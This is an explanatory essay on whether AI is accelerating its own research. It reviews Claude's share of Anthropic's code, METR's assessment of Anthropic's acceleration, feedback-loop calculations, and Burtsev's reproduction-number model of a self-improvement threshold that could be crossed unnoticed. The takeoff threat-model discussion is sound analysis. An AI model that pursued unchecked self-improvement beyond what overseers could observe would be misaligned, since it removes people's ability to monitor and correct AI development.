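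The best-known figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), which reports that Claude, the company's AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its shared codebase in May. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, that share was below 5% before the preview release of Claude Code, and each engineer now produces about eight times as much code. Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, though, because a longer program may do no more than a shorter one and people still decided what most of the code was for.

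Anthropic also compared its researchers' decisions about what to do next with Claude's. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude models released in 2025 made the better choice half the time and that Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. Choosing the next step is closer to research judgement than writing code is, but the comparison covers single decisions, and a project depends on a long series of them.

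In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led what. Under the partial-automation formula, progress accelerates by itself once AI's share of research multiplied by r exceeds 1. If leading meant doing the research outright, a 26% share and an r of 1.89, the central estimate for language models, would give a product of about 0.5. Supervised work still depends on human time, so the true product is probably lower.

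OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in September, said the company had built an "automated research intern" that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. More than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention, according to *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, September 2026). Willison (2026) reproduced an OpenAI chart showing that the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on AI agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August, or roughly $150,000 over a working year. He guessed that the steep climb from late July began when staff got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra.

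Outside tests of AI working alone have found more modest results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 two research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. A repeat of one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two cases are too few to establish a success rate, since an agent that succeeded half the time would fail both times in one out of four trials. But they suggest that engineering is no longer the hardest part of the research.

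METR tested agents on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that contestants had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and that each further 1% took roughly 16 hours of human work, worth about $2,500. METR based this cost estimate on interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimates, and called it very uncertain. Most of the human time went into ideas that failed. Six AI models started from the March 2026 record with up to $10,000 each, enough to pay people for about a 4% gain. They made only small contributions.

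Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such an agent to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot quickly clears the low branches, after which spending more on the same robot achieves little. This resembles Yudkowsky's compiler, which speeds itself up once and stops. Self-improvement would continue only if picking the low apples made it possible to build a taller robot, so an impressive list of improvements made by AI alone does not show that the self-improvement loop is strong.

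### How much faster people work with AI

Controlled trials are the most reliable way to measure uplift, because people can misjudge even whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. In a trial that METR published in 2025, 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or disallowed for each task. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but afterwards believed it had saved them 20% of their time.

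Newer models appear to speed developers up, according to the February 2026 progress report by METR (2026), but METR no longer considers the trial design reliable. Some developers refused to take part, or held back tasks they expected AI to help with, because they did not want to work without it. This makes the measured speedup too low. Many developers also run several agents at once, so the time each task takes no longer measures how much a person gets done.

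Surveys are easier to run but less trustworthy. METR (2026) asked technical workers how much AI had increased their speed and the value of their work around March 2026, and Cunningham and colleagues put the answers at 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic's researchers gave much higher figures, reporting about a fourfold gain with Claude Mythos Preview in the spring. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October, researchers using the best internal model put the average gain at about 12 times, double what staff had said about Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

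In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised an earlier staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. It also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. METR called the October figures very weak evidence because staff had put little effort into answering informal Slack polls, and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

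A twelvefold gain for individuals can mean a much smaller gain for the company. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing models, with computing power making up most of the rest. If labour counts for a third of research effort and AI multiplies it by 12 while everything else stays the same, total effort rises by a factor of the cube root of 12, or about 2.3. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (May 2026), Todd similarly thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to cause a large acceleration.

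### How fast the models are improving

If AI is speeding up research, models should eventually improve faster. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 37 benchmarks into one score, shows little sign of this so far in 2026. The best public score rose from 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, close to the trend of about 14 that Epoch AI has measured since September 2024.

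The index's growth did speed up earlier. Epoch AI found that two straight lines fitted the data best, with "reasoning" models improving roughly two to three times as fast as the others. A separate index, built from one unusual set of tests, showed no acceleration. Epoch links the change to developers using more reinforcement learning and more computing power when models answer questions. Neither requires AI to do research, so faster growth in the index does not by itself show a feedback loop.

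Anthropic measures its progress with its own version of the index. In assessing Claude Opus 4.7, it fitted a trend line through its earlier models that rose 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 was about one point above the line, within the margin of error, while the more capable Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead of the trend. Progress therefore appears to have accelerated sharply or not at all, depending on the model. In September, in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the safety document it publishes with a model), Anthropic reported no sustained twofold speed-up. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the card put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more.

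The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November. METR's researchers spent eleven weeks examining internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewing staff. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Using only Anthropic's index, they estimated 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

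METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. Researchers mostly used AI as an assistant, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR listed several ways its estimate could be wrong. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. But automating more research tasks could speed things up further. METR saw no major bottleneck for the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion because it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the work.

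Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions as a way to avoid giving other developers a roadmap for going faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research, but said it was "hard to say exactly how much".

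METR's finding and the steady public index can both be right. METR included models that Anthropic had not released, and Zvi points out that someone looking only at public models could still see one step up at Mythos and no change in the rate of progress. One company could also speed up without changing the best score across all companies.

Christiano's crossover point is where AI contributes 50% of progress. If Anthropic's pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI accounted for 80% of the rise, AI added 0.72 units out of 1.9, or about 38% of current progress. Across METR's overall range, AI's share would run from about 18% to 53%. These figures assume that human and AI contributions add together, as Christiano's example does, and leave out whatever AI contributed before October 2025. On these numbers, Anthropic is approaching the crossover point and may have reached it, which outsiders could not have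 learned from the public index.

### Whether each improvement pays for the next

Cunningham and colleagues study a feedback loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds research effort, and that effort improves algorithms. They multiply the strengths of these links, holding other inputs fixed, to see whether the product is above 1, which would mean the loop is strong enough to keep accelerating.

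The first number is r. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort both roughly triple each year, so r is ln 3 ÷ ln 3 = 1. For the second number they use the relationship between training compute and ability. Multiplying compute by about 2.7 raises a model's ECI score by about 6.5 points, and they assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. The third number, the increase in research effort for each additional ECI point, is the one they know least about. If it is x, progress accelerates by itself when

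1 × x × 6.5 > 1,

so x has to exceed about 0.15. In other words, a model one point better than the last has to make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching between them had raised its research productivity by 15%.

To estimate how close the loop is to criticality, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside Claude Code in February 2025. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Estimates of uplift in early 2025 were not clearly above zero, and Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain. Spreading that gain evenly over the 16 points gives ln 4 ÷ 16, or about 9% per point. Multiplying this by 6.5 gives a loop strength of about 0.56, a little over half the level required for criticality.

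The staff who reported the fourfold gain were using Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8, so the comparison is not quite like for like. More importantly, Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and that gains on human tasks overstate gains in total research effort. If labour again counts for a third of effort, the fourfold gain shrinks to about 1.6 times in total effort, and the loop strength falls to about 0.19.

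The answer also depends on how quickly algorithms have been improving. Cunningham and colleagues list several published estimates of this rate. The table shows the result of their calculation using each estimate and keeping everything else unchanged.

| Estimated yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Research gain needed per ECI point | Loop strength, fourfold gain in all research effort | Loop strength, fourfold gain in labour only |
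|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (initial training, small scale) | 42% | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| 2.5 times (initial training, largest scale) | 18% | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| 3 times (their choice) | 15% | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| 3.5 times (whole process) | 13% | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| 10 times (whole process) | 7% | 1.18 | 0.39 |

Nine of the ten results are below 1. The exception combines the fastest estimate of algorithmic progress with the generous reading of staff reports. The rows differ in scope as well as measurement quality, since some count only a model's initial training and others include later improvements, which matter a great deal for research ability. So the data better support the "not yet self-sustaining" reading but do not rule out the alternative. In its July note on the paper, METR called the calibration "very loose" and said a long and rapid acceleration remained possible.

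Ramez Naam similarly estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which puts its present strength between 0.1 and 0.2. The labour-only result of 0.19 for threefold progress falls just inside that range. The agreement is reassuring, but it is partly due to both estimates relying on the few figures that companies have published. Naam also warned that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be making the same mistake.

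According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Naam argued that AI could automate only short pieces of research, that research had diminishing returns, that faster progress would need exponentially more money and computing power, and that progress had not yet accelerated. METR's later assessment weakens that last claim, at least for Anthropic. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has accelerated but support the argument about diminishing returns, finding that each unit of progress has cost more than the one before.

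An average over 16 points can also hide a loop that has recently grown stronger. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. Anthropic's latest staff reports allow a crude check, since self-reported productivity doubled between Mythos 5 and the best internal model in October. If total effort also doubled, the loop would be above 1 as long as the second model scores less than about 4.5 points higher. If only labour doubled, and labour is a third of effort, the gap would have to be under about 1.5 points. Anthropic could do this calculation today with a better measure of productivity than a Slack poll.

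Cunningham and colleagues also propose measuring the link from spending. If companies divide their research budgets sensibly, the gain per ECI point should equal the share of the budget spent on running AI, multiplied by a number between 0.15 and 0.3 that reflects how far better AI can substitute for more AI. At 0.3, the loop would reach 1 once running AI took just over half of research spending. At 0.15, it would fall slightly short even if running AI took the whole budget. Nobody outside the companies knows this share. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months, but without a starting point, that could mean a rise from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%.

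Researchers inside the companies sound more alarmed than these calculations would suggest. The September 2026 paper by Hinton, Bengio and others, including OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, reportedly places the newest systems near a turning point. According to Exame's *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study* (September 2026), some tentative extrapolations in the paper have AI automating months-long research projects by mid-2028. Pachocki and Clark can see data that Cunningham and colleagues cannot, so their concern deserves weight. But the length of the projects AI can complete is evidence about the share of research it could do, not about how much each improvement would add to the next. A feedback loop at half strength and rising could fairly be called near a turning point, so the paper and the calculations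 do not contradict each other.

### Crossing the threshold without noticing

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a similar condition using a "reproduction number", a term borrowed from epidemiology. This number is the gain in research productivity from a better model, multiplied by the fraction of that gain that survives testing and review and gets into the next model, and divided by how much harder further progress has become.

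Suppose, with invented numbers, that a better model could raise research productivity by 30%, slow reviews let only half of that gain through, and the same step makes further progress 20% harder. The reproduction number is 15% divided by 20%, or 0.75. If the company then speeds up its reviews so that 80% of the gain gets through, the number rises to 1.2. The company has crossed the threshold of 1 with the same model, so a chart of model ability would not show the change. Burtsev concludes that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a self-amplifying loop.

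In Burtsev's model, as in the economists' models, little would happen at first. However much effort a company puts in, the growth rate of the extra gains cannot exceed the logarithm of the reproduction number divided by the length of a development cycle. With a six-month cycle, the gains would take at least 1.9 years to double at a reproduction number of 1.2, but could double every six months at a reproduction number of 2.

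Measuring one company at a time could miss the threshold. Burtsev shows that several companies can together sustain a loop that none could sustain alone, because improvements spread through publications, shared tools and staff who change jobs. If two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own work and 0.4 from the other's, the combined figure is 1.1. METR cannot measure this combined figure from its access to Anthropic alone, however deep that access is.

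### What the measurements do to the threshold argument

The strong version of the threshold argument, that steady progress beforehand is no guide to what follows, now looks hard to defend for runaway feedback and research automation. Every quantity in the calculations already has a value, well before any takeoff, and some researchers have changed their forecasts in response. Zvi cites the responses of Christiano and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as two prominent reactions to METR's assessment. It would be odd for a measurement of current progress to change anyone's forecast if that progress were no guide to takeoff.

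The weak version holds up better. According to Zvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, though both follow AI progress closely and had seen the public curves. Outsiders were in a worse position to judge. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's finding that Anthropic's public risk report of August "overall understates" the acceleration then under way. People inside a company can therefore see signs of an approaching threshold that are largely hidden from outsiders.

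Fermi's inverse plot can be applied to AI research by treating human work as the outside source. The inverse of the speed-up then falls towards zero as k approaches 1. It was 1 in October 2025 and, on METR's central estimate, 0.5 a year later. A straight line through those readings reaches zero in October 2027, or between April 2027 and early 2030 across METR's range. These dates are not forecasts, because the calculation attributes the whole speed-up to AI, assumes that the pace has settled, and uses only two readings. Two readings gave a badly misleading result in the reactor handbook's example. A few more assessments like METR's, made regularly and at several companies, would narrow the range considerably.

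In Christiano's worked example, the speed of progress after the crossover point takes about 19 months to double again without feedback but only about eight with it. If Anthropic is near the crossover, the difference should begin to show during 2027.

Proponents can answer that their argument need not rely on the threshold these measurements concern. The shares of code and research attributed to AI are self-reported descriptions of who did the work, and even a reliable estimate of k for today's methods would not be evidence about a core of generality or an unknown missing piece. The measurements are compatible with this answer. METR's finding covers well-specified tasks, and Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the wider economy. In their model, AI progress could speed up sharply on the narrow abilities while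 barely changing on the broad ones. They add that a narrow system might still happen to find a broader ability, such as learning efficiently while in use, which would look like a sudden jump to everyone else.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Noahpinion quotes, expects AI to improve at AI research as it did at mathematics, because both reward persistence in collecting easy gains. Models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, and three years later, by his account, one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. But much of that progress was visible as it happened, including the Olympiad gold medals of 2025. If research ability follows the same path, forecasters could still badly misjudge its speed, as several did with mathematics, but they could use intermediate results to correct their forecasts.
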